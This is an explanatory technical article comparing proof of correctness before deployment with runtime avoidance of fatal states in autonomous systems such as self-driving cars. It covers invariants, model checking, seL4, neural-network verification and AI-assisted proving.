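# Avoiding fatal states in autonomous systems, compared with proving full correctness before deployment

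## How a system's states divide into trustworthy, recoverable and fatal

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a drone, is a machine or program that pursues goals without a person steering it and adjusts to changes in its surroundings. When a failure could kill someone, the builders need to be able to explain in what sense the system is correct. Engineers do this in two main ways. The older is to prove, before deployment, that every situation the system can get into is acceptable. The newer is to accept that the system will sometimes get into unacceptable situations, and guarantee only that it can recover from them.

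*System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) compares these answers by dividing a system's possible states into three groups. (IoT is the "internet of things", or networks of connected devices.) Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble, helped to invent model checking, the automated and exhaustive checking of system models. His division uses standard terms from that field.

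### States, events and requirements

A *state* is everything about the system and its surroundings that determines what can happen next. For a car approaching an obstacle, the state has to include speed as well as distance, because a car 30 m away can easily stop in time at 5 m/s but may be unable to avoid a collision at 25 m/s.

A *transition* is a step from one state to another. *Principles of Safe Autonomy* (Mitra, 2026), a University of Illinois course reader, defines a state machine by its states, start states and permitted transitions. A traffic light has the states green, yellow and red, starts at green, and has one transition out of each colour. An *execution* is a sequence of states that begins in a start state and follows permitted transitions. A state is *reachable* if some execution arrives at it. All of the traffic light's states are reachable within two transitions. A car model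 with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, and which of them are reachable depends on where the car starts and what its software does.

Some transitions are outside the system's control. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, separates controllable actions, which the system triggers, from uncontrollable ones, which are changes in the environment. A self-driving car controls its braking, for example, but not whether a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A plan for avoiding a bad state therefore has to work whatever the environment does. Sifakis describes such a plan as identifying a part of the state graph that excludes the bad state and that no uncontrollable action leads out of. In one of Mitra's models, the car in front may drive at any speed from zero to a maximum, and the controller of the car behind has to keep its distance in every case.

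A *requirement* is a property that every execution must have. A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, such as the car coming within half a metre of another car, and a liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its destination. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced both terms for programs that run several processes at once. A safety requirement fails at a definite moment and nothing that happens later can repair it, whereas a liveness requirement has no definite moment of failure because the good thing may still happen. Adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. For example, "the car clears the intersection within 20 seconds" fails at the 20-second mark if the car is still in the intersection.

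A guarantee that a system stays out of fatal states is a safety guarantee. It does not ensure that the system is useful, since a car that never leaves the garage also meets it.

Engineers can look for evidence that a system meets its requirements by testing or by verification. A test runs the system from one starting point with one sequence of inputs and checks the result. A failed test shows an execution that breaks the requirement and often points to the fault. Passing many tests proves much less. Mitra notes that even a machine with finitely many states can have infinitely many executions, and that a machine with 10⁵⁰ states may be impossible to test exhaustively even when each state has only one successor.

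In Sifakis's account, verification differs from testing in that it aims to be exhaustive and to give conclusive evidence that a model of the system has the property in question. A standard way to do this without listing every state, even when there are infinitely many, is to find an *inductive invariant*. This is a set of states that contains all the start states and no bad states, and that no transition leads out of. The system starts inside the set and every transition keeps it there, so every reachable state is in the set and none is bad.

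The proof's weakness is that it is about a mathematical model. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), which concerns systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, warns that a system with a valid proof can still fail when its environment departs from the design's assumptions.

### Sifakis's three groups and two standards

Sifakis calls a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design and software errors, hardware failures, mistakes and attacks by users, and disturbances from the physical world. He distinguishes this from optimisation, which concerns how well the system uses time, memory and energy. In a trustworthy state, therefore, the system meets its requirements.

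Sifakis divides all other states, which are non-trustworthy, into fatal and non-fatal. Fatal states are those "at which system trustworthiness is definitely compromised". Non-fatal states are recoverable because the system can detect them early enough to force a timely return to a trustworthy state. It does this through a detection, isolation and recovery (DIR) mechanism, which detects a fault, contains its effects and restores the system.

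Write R for the set of reachable states, T for the trustworthy ones and N for the recoverable ones. The two standards are then:

- *Correctness at design time*: R ⊆ T. The builders have proved every reachable state trustworthy. Sifakis describes this as the ideal case.
- *Avoidance of fatal states*: R ⊆ T ∪ N, with a timely return assured from every reachable state in N.

Any system that meets the first standard also meets the second. The second is looser because it lets the system leave the trustworthy states, but it still applies to every reachable state. Avoiding fatal states in every test so far therefore does not show that a car meets it. Sifakis presents the two standards as extremes and favours a mixture, in which the builders establish the predictable critical properties in advance and leave the highly uncertain ones to detection and correction during operation.

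His name for the second standard is "partial correctness", which is unfortunate because the phrase already had a settled meaning in program proving. According to *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs*, Tony Hoare recast an earlier method of Robert Floyd's and wrote P{S}Q to mean that if condition P holds before program S starts, then condition Q holds when S terminates. The formula doesn't require S to terminate, so a sorting program that runs for ever without producing a list is partially correct in this sense.

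Hoare uses "partial" to mean that the formula doesn't guarantee the program will finish, and the formula puts no condition on the states the program passes through along the way. Sifakis uses it to mean that some of those states may be untrustworthy. Hoare's condition Q describes the final state, which a car's control software may not have because it is supposed to keep running. Calling Sifakis's property "avoiding fatal states" is less likely to cause confusion.

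### Why some harmless-looking states are fatal

A state can be fatal before any accident has happened. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a control engineering tutorial on runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates and overriding it when it is about to become unsafe. The tutorial explains why a state can already be fatal by distinguishing two sets of states.

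The *constraint set* contains every state that currently satisfies the safety constraints. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman aircraft flying in formation with a leader, where the two must always stay at least 30 m apart. If the wingman is slightly more than 30 m away but closing too fast to turn, climb or descend out of the way, the state is still in the constraint set even though a violation is inevitable.

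The *safe set* leaves such states out. It is a part of the constraint set that the system, once inside, never leaves:

x(t₀) ∈ C_S implies x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀, where C_S ⊆ C_A.

Here x(t) is the state at time t, C_A is the constraint set and C_S is the safe set. The *viability kernel* is the largest safe set that any permissible controller could achieve. No sequence of control inputs can keep the system safe for ever if it starts outside the kernel.

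There are two kinds of fatal state. Harm states lie outside the constraint set, which means a violation has already occurred. In doomed states, which are inside the constraint set but outside the viability kernel, a violation has not yet occurred but can no longer be avoided. Sifakis does not draw this distinction, but the phrase "definitely compromised" fits both kinds.

To be useful, the definition of a fatal state must include doomed states, from which a collision is unavoidable. Suppose an override triggers whenever the system is about to enter a fatal state. If only collisions count as fatal, the override triggers an instant before impact, too late for the brakes to prevent it. The system must never collide under either definition, but including doomed states means it has to act earlier, while it can still avoid the collision.

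A state can be fatal even when harm is not certain. Hobbs and colleagues define safety as freedom from conditions that would lead to an unacceptable loss in a worst-case environment. With the same caution, we can call a state fatal if no available action can be relied on to prevent harm. For example, a driver who will hit a deer unless it runs is in a fatal state, even if the deer happens to run.

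### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) straight towards a stationary obstacle, with no room to steer around it, and its brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second. Ignoring reaction time, the car takes 20/8 = 2.5 seconds to stop, at an average speed of 10 m/s, so it needs 25 m and any shorter gap is fatal. In general, the stopping distance from speed v at deceleration a is v²/(2a).

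Suppose the design also requires a gap of at least 50 m at this speed. A car with a gap between 25 and 50 m has broken this rule but can still stop in time, so its state is recoverable.

| Gap at 20 m/s | In the terms of Sifakis | In the terms of Hobbs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m or more | Trustworthy | Inside the safe set |
| 25 m to 50 m | Non-fatal, given timely detection and recovery | Inside the safe set |
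| Above 0 m, below 25 m | Fatal (doomed) | Inside the constraint set, outside the safe set |
| Collision | Fatal (harm) | Outside the constraint set |

The 25 m line is sharp. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) examines Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for self-driving cars, and proves the corresponding result for two cars driving towards each other. Its invariant requires that the points at which the two cars would come to rest do not cross, each point lying v²/(2a) ahead of its car. The paper then shows that starting closer than the prescribed distance, by however small an amount, can lead to a collision. (The prescribed distance also allows for response time.)

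The 50 m line is a choice, but it need not be arbitrary. Mitra proves a similar car safe with a cruder argument. Braking lasts at most v/a seconds and the car never exceeds its initial speed while braking, so it covers at most v²/a, which is 50 m for the car here. This bound is twice as large as necessary. A designer who adopted it as the rule would have a simple proof and would also gain a 25 m band in which to recover from mistakes.

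The v²/a rule also determines when the car has recovered, because the required gap shrinks as the car slows. Suppose the car is 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s and brakes fully. After 20 m it has slowed to about 8.9 m/s and the remaining gap is 10 m, which is what the rule requires at that speed. The car is back in a trustworthy state about 1.4 seconds after it began to brake, and if it keeps braking it stops 5 m short of the obstacle.

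If the gap had been 24 m, the same braking would have ended in a collision at 4 m/s, and from 10 m the collision would have been at about 15.5 m/s. Both starting states are fatal, but the difference in impact speed could easily decide whether someone dies. "Fatal" means that the system can no longer meet the safety requirement, and the three-way division doesn't distinguish between better and worse outcomes. Braking hard in a fatal state is still well worth doing because it can make the collision less severe.

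### What recoverability depends on

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the car's controller as well as on speed and distance, although the table makes it look like a matter of speed and distance alone. Hobbs and colleagues stress that safety in their sense belongs to the system together with its controller, and is undefined without one. If the same car has an automatic backup that brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. The whole band from 25 to 50 m is then fatal for that car at that speed, even though its brakes could have stopped it in time. The viability kernel contains every state from which some controller could keep the car safe, so it can include states from which the controller its engineers installed will not recover.

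The state a system should recover to depends on the kind of machine. A car can stop and stay stopped, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its backup may fly it into a safe holding circle. A spacecraft may move to an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour.

A monitor also has to trigger recovery by judging from observations whether an override is needed. If a car's sensors miss an obstacle 40 m away, the car will hit it, even though it has enough room to stop with 15 m to spare. Sifakis defines a state as non-fatal only if the system can detect it early enough, so a state that the brakes could handle but the monitor cannot detect in time is fatal.

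At 20 m/s, the car in the simple example crosses the entire recoverable band in 1.25 seconds, so a monitor that checked every 1.5 seconds could find it trustworthy at one check and in a fatal state at the next. Any reaction time also has to fit within those 1.25 seconds. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) sets two conditions on timing. The interval between checks must be short enough that the monitor misses no bad situation, and once the risk exceeds the acceptable level, the backup must be able to restore a safer state within a fixed time without passing through a bad state on the way. A promise to recover eventually would be a liveness property, which no delay, however long, could violate. The deadline makes it a safety property, which is violated if the system has not recovered when the time runs out.

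The road surface is strictly part of the state, because it helps determine what happens next. But every practical model includes only a few variables, so two situations that look identical in the model can differ in reality. A gap of 30 m at 20 m/s is recoverable on a dry road but may well be fatal on a wet one.

*Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) replaces the braking formula with a function that gives each vehicle's minimum braking distance at each speed. Each vehicle keeps to speeds at which it can stop within a stretch of road reserved for it. The guarantee holds only if every vehicle stays within its stretch and a coordinating component keeps finding new stretches that do not cross. If the coordinator assigns the same piece of road to two vehicles at once, a vehicle that has followed its own rule can still be in a fatal state.

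In his second paper of 2018, Sifakis considers this dependence on circumstances a main obstacle to applying established recovery methods to autonomous systems. For small, centralised systems, engineers list the harmful events and design a DIR mechanism for each. He cites a US Department of Transportation typology that sorts the situations leading up to light-vehicle crashes into 37 categories. One category is "vehicle failure", and finding a recovery policy for it alone takes further complex analysis, because the right response depends on the conditions in which the failure occurs. He concludes that the analysis for autonomous systems must cover whole classes of situations rather than individual cases, and that it must be conservative. For the car, this means setting the fatal threshold above 25 m and treating some recoverable states as fatal, so that the threshold remains valid on a worse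 road.

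## The case for proving correctness before deployment

A proof can cover states that no test reaches, including combinations of circumstances that the designers never thought to try. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that got into trouble even though every component did its job. A planner chose the path. A safety system braked hard when the car strayed from the path and came too close to an obstacle. A steering controller limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering mechanism. When the car had to turn sharply from a low speed to merge into traffic, with a concrete barrier beside the road, it could not steer quickly enough and headed for the barrier. The safety system then slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit further, and the car could get stuck in this cycle in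 the middle of an intersection.

The cause was an unfortunate choice of parameters for the planner's paths. Each function works when an engineer tests it alone, and a simulation shows the fault only if it happens to combine the tight turn, the low speed and the barrier. Verification checks such combinations systematically. When a requirement fails, verification can produce an execution that violates it, which gives the engineers a concrete failure to fix.

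Designers who try to prove a system correct before deployment can fix the flaws they find before those flaws endanger anyone. A system that relies on recovery may first enter an unforeseen state on a public road, where its designers learn whether the recovery works only by putting passengers at risk.

Certification has long required evidence in advance. Sifakis reports that safety standards generally require builders to provide "conclusive evidence" at design time that the system can cope with any critical mishap. Aircraft makers may not modify the product afterwards, so they buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production. The reliability target for an aircraft is around 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

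These standards support establishing safety before deployment, but they do not require mathematical proof. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, replaced DO-178B in 2011. Its objectives become more demanding as the consequences of failure get worse, and developers meet most of them by reviewing the software, tracing each requirement to code and testing thoroughly. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proof to replace some of the tests. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, reached its second edition in 2018 and recommends formal verification only for its higher risk classes. Sifakis himself says that such standards cannot guarantee the absence of bugs. A certified aircraft has not met his standard of correctness at design time, which requires proof that every reachable state is trustworthy.

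He also argues that they cannot handle machine-learning software, because nobody can check it against requirements. In 2018, manufacturers were certifying their own self-driving cars. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop of verification and robotics specialists, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) consider the assurance of autonomous systems still unresolved.

### Proof by inductive invariant

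A small example shows what it takes to find an inductive invariant, a set of harmless states that a system starts in and cannot leave.

Take the car that brakes at a = 8 m/s² and give it a simple controller. Every τ = 0.1 seconds, the controller works out whether the car could still stop in time if it held its speed v for one more interval. If so, it holds the speed, and if not, it brakes fully for the interval. The bad states are those in which the car reaches the obstacle while still moving. Let d be the gap to the obstacle. The proposed invariant is that the gap is at least the stopping distance:

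d ≥ v²/(2a).

The proof has three steps.

1. *The invariant holds initially.* If the car starts 100 m away at 20 m/s, its stopping distance is 25 m.
2. *Every transition preserves it.* The controller holds the speed only if d − vτ ≥ v²/(2a), which is exactly the invariant for the next state. If it brakes instead, the gap shrinks by vτ − aτ²/2. The stopping distance becomes (v − aτ)²/(2a), which is smaller than before by the same amount, so the inequality survives. (If the car comes to rest within the interval, it covers v²/(2a), which is no more than the gap.)
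3. *It excludes the bad states.* A moving car has a positive stopping distance, so by the invariant it also has a positive gap.

This short argument covers every starting speed and gap that satisfy the inequality, and there are infinitely many of them.

The difficult part is choosing an invariant strong enough to rule out states in which a collision is unavoidable. The more obvious invariant, "the car has not hit the obstacle", is true in every reachable state, but it fails the second step, which has to work for every state in the proposed set. That set includes a car 1 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, which has not hit anything yet but is about to. The controller would never let the car get into that state, but the proof can't assume this. The braking formula supplies a strong enough invariant for a car on a straight road, but for a large program, finding the invariants is much of the work.

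### Model checking as exhaustive search

Model checking replaces this insight with computation. The simplest model checker begins with the start states, generates every state reachable in one transition, and repeats this from each new state, recording the states it has visited. If it finds a bad state, it reports the path that led there. If it runs out of new states without finding a bad one, no bad state is reachable.

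Model checking suits decision-making software, which often has few enough states for a computer to check but too many for a person. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a planner for driving manoeuvres that begins as a machine with fewer than five states. After engineers handle the special cases that come up in testing, it may have grown into three interacting machines with more than 20 states each. That makes at least 8,000 combinations, which an engineer can hardly analyse by hand but a model checker can visit almost instantly.

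The number of combinations soon defeats computers too. A system of 20 components with 10 states each has 10²⁰ global states, because each component multiplies the total by ten. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years to visit them all. This is the *state explosion* problem. Not every combination need be reachable, and model checkers reduce the work by handling large groups of states together or by merging states that differ only in irrelevant details. These techniques have made many large systems checkable, but they depend on the system having some regularity to exploit. (For some models with continuous motion or unlimited memory, no algorithm can decide reachability in every case.)

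In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) avoid much of the state explosion by checking only the component that makes the high-level choices. An unmanned aircraft has a continuous range of positions and speeds, but the program that decides where it should go rarely uses the exact sensor values and may depend only on whether a value has crossed a threshold. Their tool checks every possible execution of the actual decision program, so nobody has to write a separate model of it that might be wrong.

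### Proving that code refines a specification

Software as complex as an operating system needs a different method, in which people write the proof and a computer checks it. They begin with a specification, a simplified machine that describes what the software should do. For example, the specification may represent the programs waiting to run as a set, while the code stores them in linked lists scattered through memory.

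The prover defines which states of the code correspond to which states of the specification. The proof then shows that the code starts in a state that corresponds to a start state of the specification, and that whenever the code takes a step from a corresponding state, the specification permits a matching step after which the two states still correspond. By induction, the code can do only what the specification allows. The code is then a *refinement* of the specification, so any safety property of the specification also holds for the code.

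Proofs of full correctness are too long and tedious for human reviewers to check reliably, so a program called a proof assistant checks each inference. The checking program can be small enough for people to inspect.

### What full proof has achieved

seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls the access that other programs have to memory and the processor. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification. It follows that the kernel will never crash or perform an unsafe operation. They believed it to be the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

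The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project, including design and research into new methods, took about 25 person-years, or one person-year for about every 300 lines proved.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the kernel's verified code in more than 15 years of testing and deployment. The foundation promotes the kernel and has an interest in saying so, but it also reports defects in configurations that the proofs do not cover, such as the multicore version, and small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel.

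The proof also depends on fewer assumptions than it once did. Klein, Andronick and colleagues assumed in *seL4* (2010) that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code were correct. Later work proved that the binary program matches the C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Heiser (2026) adds that seL4 has a sound analysis of its longest possible execution times, which matters for any system that has to react before a deadline. The first analysis became outdated after Arm stopped publishing instruction timings for its processors, and the team had to redo it for another type of processor. The verification still covers seL4 only when it runs on a single processor core.

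Maintaining a proof also takes continuing work. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the proofs had passed a million lines, and the developers have to update them whenever they change the code.

CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine code. Xavier Leroy proved that the machine code behaves as the source program does. In *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009), he reported that the work took 42,000 lines for the Coq proof assistant and about three person-years. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) independently tested CompCert and a range of other compilers on randomly generated programs, and found hundreds of bugs overall. Some were in the unproved parts of CompCert, but in about six processor-years of searching they found none of the middle-stage errors that turned up in every other compiler. This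 is probably the best evidence that proof eliminates errors.

A proof does not rule out errors in the code, specifications and tools it relies on. Fonseca and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose builders had proved that groups of networked computers would stay consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the distributed protocols, which are hard to get right by testing.

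This study shows that the proofs worked where they applied, but it undermines any claim that the systems as a whole were correct. For an autonomous vehicle, the part the proofs don't cover would be much larger, since it includes the sensors, the motors and the road.

### How far neural-network verification reaches

A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers set by training, so there is no readable code to compare with a specification. But the network is a mathematical function, so a verifier can try to prove that every input in some region produces an acceptable output. Katz and colleagues did this in *Reluplex* (2017) for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs.

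*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still uses these networks as a benchmark. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

The leading verifiers combine bounds with case splitting. Suppose a network with two neurons computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

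and the requirement is that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that bounds them separately can conclude only that y is at most 2. It then splits the range at zero. When x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1. The other half is symmetrical, so the requirement holds. With n neurons that may be on or off there can be 2ⁿ cases, and much of the progress since Reluplex has come from tighter bounds that make most of the splits unnecessary.

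The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The problems vary a great deal in size and in how much they ask for:

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | A set of states satisfies the constraints and no step leads out of it, for systems with two to six state variables |
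| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The turn advice is acceptable over ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | An image keeps its label when each colour value changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | An image keeps its label when selected pixels, from one to all of them, change slightly |

The proofs for small control networks come closest to establishing correctness at design time, because they concern an inductive invariant that must hold throughout a bounded state space. The properties proved for the largest networks are much weaker. A proof that one photograph of a dog keeps its label under tiny pixel changes does not cover the next photograph of a dog. The 138 million parameters are therefore a poor measure of how close verification is to covering a whole perception system.

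Making a network easier to verify can also make it worse at its task. One benchmark uses image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The better of the benchmark's two networks trained for pixel changes of up to 8/255 reached about 58%, and the verifier could certify only about 35% of the test images as both correctly classified and robust. Even with this training, 2,994 of 60,000 checks across the benchmark's six networks failed to finish within 1,000 seconds.

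The verifiers also make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. They hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already check seL4's proofs.

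Most of these properties concern a single output from the network, but a car's safety depends on thousands of successive outputs, each of which affects what the sensors receive next. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report on a separate competition for networks operating in this kind of feedback loop.

### Sifakis's objections and the replies

Sifakis accepts that model checking was a breakthrough and thinks engineers should verify small systems wherever it is practical. He doubts they can extend the method to a whole autonomous system.

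One of his reasons is that automated verification needs a model of the whole system. He says that, despite intensive research, nobody had found a way to infer a whole system's properties automatically from those of its parts with reasonable effort. State explosion then makes large systems infeasible to verify. He estimates that the design methods behind critical systems work only for systems of up to some hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

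Engineers may not need to verify every part of a system if a proved part limits the damage the others can do. The seL4 kernel was designed for this. According to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, Proofcraft has completed the proof that on 64-bit Arm processors the kernel isolates the applications running on it, so that an attack on an unimportant one cannot spread to a critical one. An engineer could then concentrate on proving the critical application, which might be a monitor or a backup controller. But isolation controls only what passes through the kernel, so it can't stop a faulty planner that is authorized to choose the path from choosing a dangerous one.

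Sifakis also objects that models of the environment are not faithful enough. A verification result applies to the real system only if the model accounts for the critical events that could occur, and their number grows explosively as the system becomes more complex and more open to its surroundings. Aircraft designers can analyse the dangerous situations in advance and leave the rest to the pilots. He considers that impossible for a car that has to drive itself among pedestrians and other traffic.

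Fisher and colleagues agree that no model of the real world will ever be precise, so they verify the program's decisions instead of their outcomes. They assume that any input may arrive at any time, and prove that the program never chooses an option that its stored information marks as unsafe. If they know more about the environment, they can add that knowledge as an explicit assumption and prove stronger conclusions. An accident could still happen if the program's information is wrong.

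This guarantee could matter a great deal in an investigation after an accident, but it falls far short of ensuring safety. A car can satisfy it and still drive into an obstacle at full speed because its sensors missed the obstacle.

In one case study described by Farrell and colleagues, engineers wrote 20 formal requirements for a robotic arm that grasps debris in space, such as avoiding collisions and touching the target in the right place. They checked the system with a program verifier and monitored it during operation. Some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into the limitations of the physical hardware, which shows how a model can differ from the world in practice. The requirements were still useful because the monitors could detect faults that the engineers injected.

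Writing requirements down formally is itself hard. Sifakis points to a list of 28 abilities that researchers in California proposed for self-driving cars, including navigating a parking lot and responding to members of the public who direct traffic after a crash. To verify the latter, someone would have to define, in terms of sensor readings, what counts as a person directing traffic. Sifakis calls breaking such requirements down into checkable properties a seemingly insurmountable problem.

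Supporters of proof can concede much of this and still prove the requirements that matter most, since "do not hit anything" is easier to formalise than "park sensibly". They can also point out that attempting a proof exposes mistakes. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues give an example from Singapore, where one official driving handbook suggests leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and another prohibits crossing a double white line. A car cannot follow both rules when passing a badly parked vehicle in a narrow lane. It is better for the designers to find this conflict and decide which rule gives way before the car is deployed. However, *trustworthiness* in Sifakis's sense includes all the expected behaviour, and a proof of a few selected properties falls well short of it.

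His last technical objection is that learned components lack a specification to verify them against. For example, nobody develops an image classifier from requirements that state how a dog looks different from a cat. VNN-COMP has weakened this objection for networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as ACAS Xu, where engineers can state what advice would be wrong. For perception, the benchmarks mostly avoid the missing specification by requiring only that small changes to an image not change the answer.

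A more ambitious VNN-COMP benchmark joins a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle from a camera image to another network that generates such images. The generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and the verifier checks that the estimated distance stays close to the one the generator received. The requirement is easy to state because the correct answer is part of the input. But the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If real fog looks different from generated fog, the result does not apply to real fog. This approach therefore replaces the objection about learned components with the objection about unfaithful models.

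### Proofs written by AI

The objection that proofs take too much work is the one most likely to weaken with time. AI is well suited to writing machine-checked proofs because a proof assistant rejects any step that does not follow. A language model can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, and nobody has to trust the model to know that the tenth proof is valid.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. On the related task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Models have improved considerably since then, so these figures probably understate what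 they can do now. However, most of the problems were small, while a kernel's proof depends on thousands of interdependent invariants.

There is less evidence for software of that size. Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4 proof corpus (full library)*, a web page of benchmark results, lists a method called Stepwise at 36.2% coverage of the seL4 proofs in March 2026, against 15% for an automated method called Hammer. The page does not define coverage, so the figures support little more than a guess that automation is advancing on real systems code but is still far from replacing the experts. Even partial automation could be valuable for maintenance, because someone has to repair old proofs each time the code changes.

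AI also helps to build the verification tools. Two researchers used the AI coding tool Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the competition recorded no incorrect results from it. Specialist groups have spent years developing this kind of software, though the two researchers could draw on published methods. A tool like this needs more scrutiny than an AI-written proof, because no proof assistant checks its answers.

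*VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) tested whether AI models can write specifications by asking them to turn informal descriptions of 189 programming tasks into formal requirements in Lean. The best model at the time produced a correct and complete specification for 51% of the tasks on its first attempt, but only 3.6% of the proofs, so writing specifications was, if anything, the easier task. However, the researchers could tell which specifications were right because they already had reference answers. An engineer who asks a model to formalise "respond to citizens directing traffic after a crash" has no reference answer to check the result against.

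A proof assistant gives no warning if the specification is wrong. It will accept a valid proof that a car always keeps 2 m from every *detected* pedestrian, even if the engineer meant every pedestrian. AI can help by drafting requirements, looking for conflicts between them and suggesting situations in which a car could satisfy them all and still hurt someone. People then have to decide whether the requirements describe what they want. Proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, which would rely on proofs about AI systems themselves, face the same problem. If proofs become easy to produce, the remaining errors will mostly be in the specifications and in the assumptions about the world, where Fonseca and colleagues have already found some bugs.

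## The case for guaranteeing only that fatal states are avoided

A proof about a system in the open world depends on a list of what might happen there. Sifakis argues that nobody can complete that list for a car in city traffic. He proposes proving less about the car in advance and having it respond to danger as it arises.

Sifakis describes uncertainty as the gap between a system's average and extreme behaviour. Some of it comes from the surroundings, where demand fluctuates, other agents move and attackers devise new methods. The rest comes from the hardware. Components age, and the time even a simple instruction takes varies because modern processors fetch data from several levels of memory and predict which instructions to run next. Designers who plan for the extremes build in capacity that the system seldom uses.

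A system in operation has information that its designers lacked, such as which road a car is on, so it doesn't have to consider every case they did. Sifakis notes that exploring a limited distance into the future from the current state may be enough for a simple goal such as avoiding harmful states. For example, a car that needs 2.5 seconds to stop can check whether braking now would still work by considering the worst that could happen in those 2.5 seconds, and can ignore the rest of the state space.

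One approach combines proof with monitoring, and designers record at each step which properties they have proved and which they have left for monitoring. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) suggest which properties might belong in each group. Short-term goals, such as keeping a safe distance, are usually easy to formalise, and established control theory can meet them. Medium-term goals, such as overtaking, are the hardest because the car has to stay safe while other road users behave unpredictably. They think engineers can prove a collision-avoidance system correct under stated conditions, but would still have to show that the car as a whole behaves well. For systems with learned components, they propose "relative verification", which means proving the other components correct on the assumption that the learned ones are correct.

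### From one mechanism per hazard to one for many

The established method, detection, isolation and recovery (DIR), deals with hazards one at a time. The system first detects that something has gone wrong, for example because two sensors disagree. It then isolates the fault to contain its effects. Sifakis and Harel mention firewalls for this, and partitions that protect one program's memory and processor time from faults in another. Finally, it restores the service, perhaps by returning to a saved state or switching to spare hardware. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a component compute the same result and a vote discards any result that differs from the other two, so one copy can fail without any visible effect.

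Designing a mechanism for each hazard works well for known parts that fail in known ways. Sifakis and Harel consider it prohibitive for most of the risks an autonomous system faces. They cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles. A mechanism designed for one hazard may not cope when two occur together, and 176 hazards form 15,400 pairs and 893,200 triples.

The method is also wasteful, because designers estimate the worst case for each hazard separately and permanently reserve resources for it. Suppose a drone might need 20% of its battery to get home against a headwind, 15% to circle while it regains a lost radio link and 10% to fly around a storm. With separate reserves, the drone must always hold back 45% of its battery. A controller that managed a single reserve might hold back only 25% and turn for home as soon as conditions threatened to use it up. But this is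 safe only if the three hazards never all reach their worst case on the same flight, or if the controller can always turn back early enough.

Sifakis proposes replacing the separate mechanisms with one adaptive mechanism that manages the whole system's resources. It allocates resources to critical goals first, then gives what is left to goals that the system only has to try to meet. It uses a predictive model to choose an objective for the current state, plans how to achieve it, and updates the model as it monitors the results.

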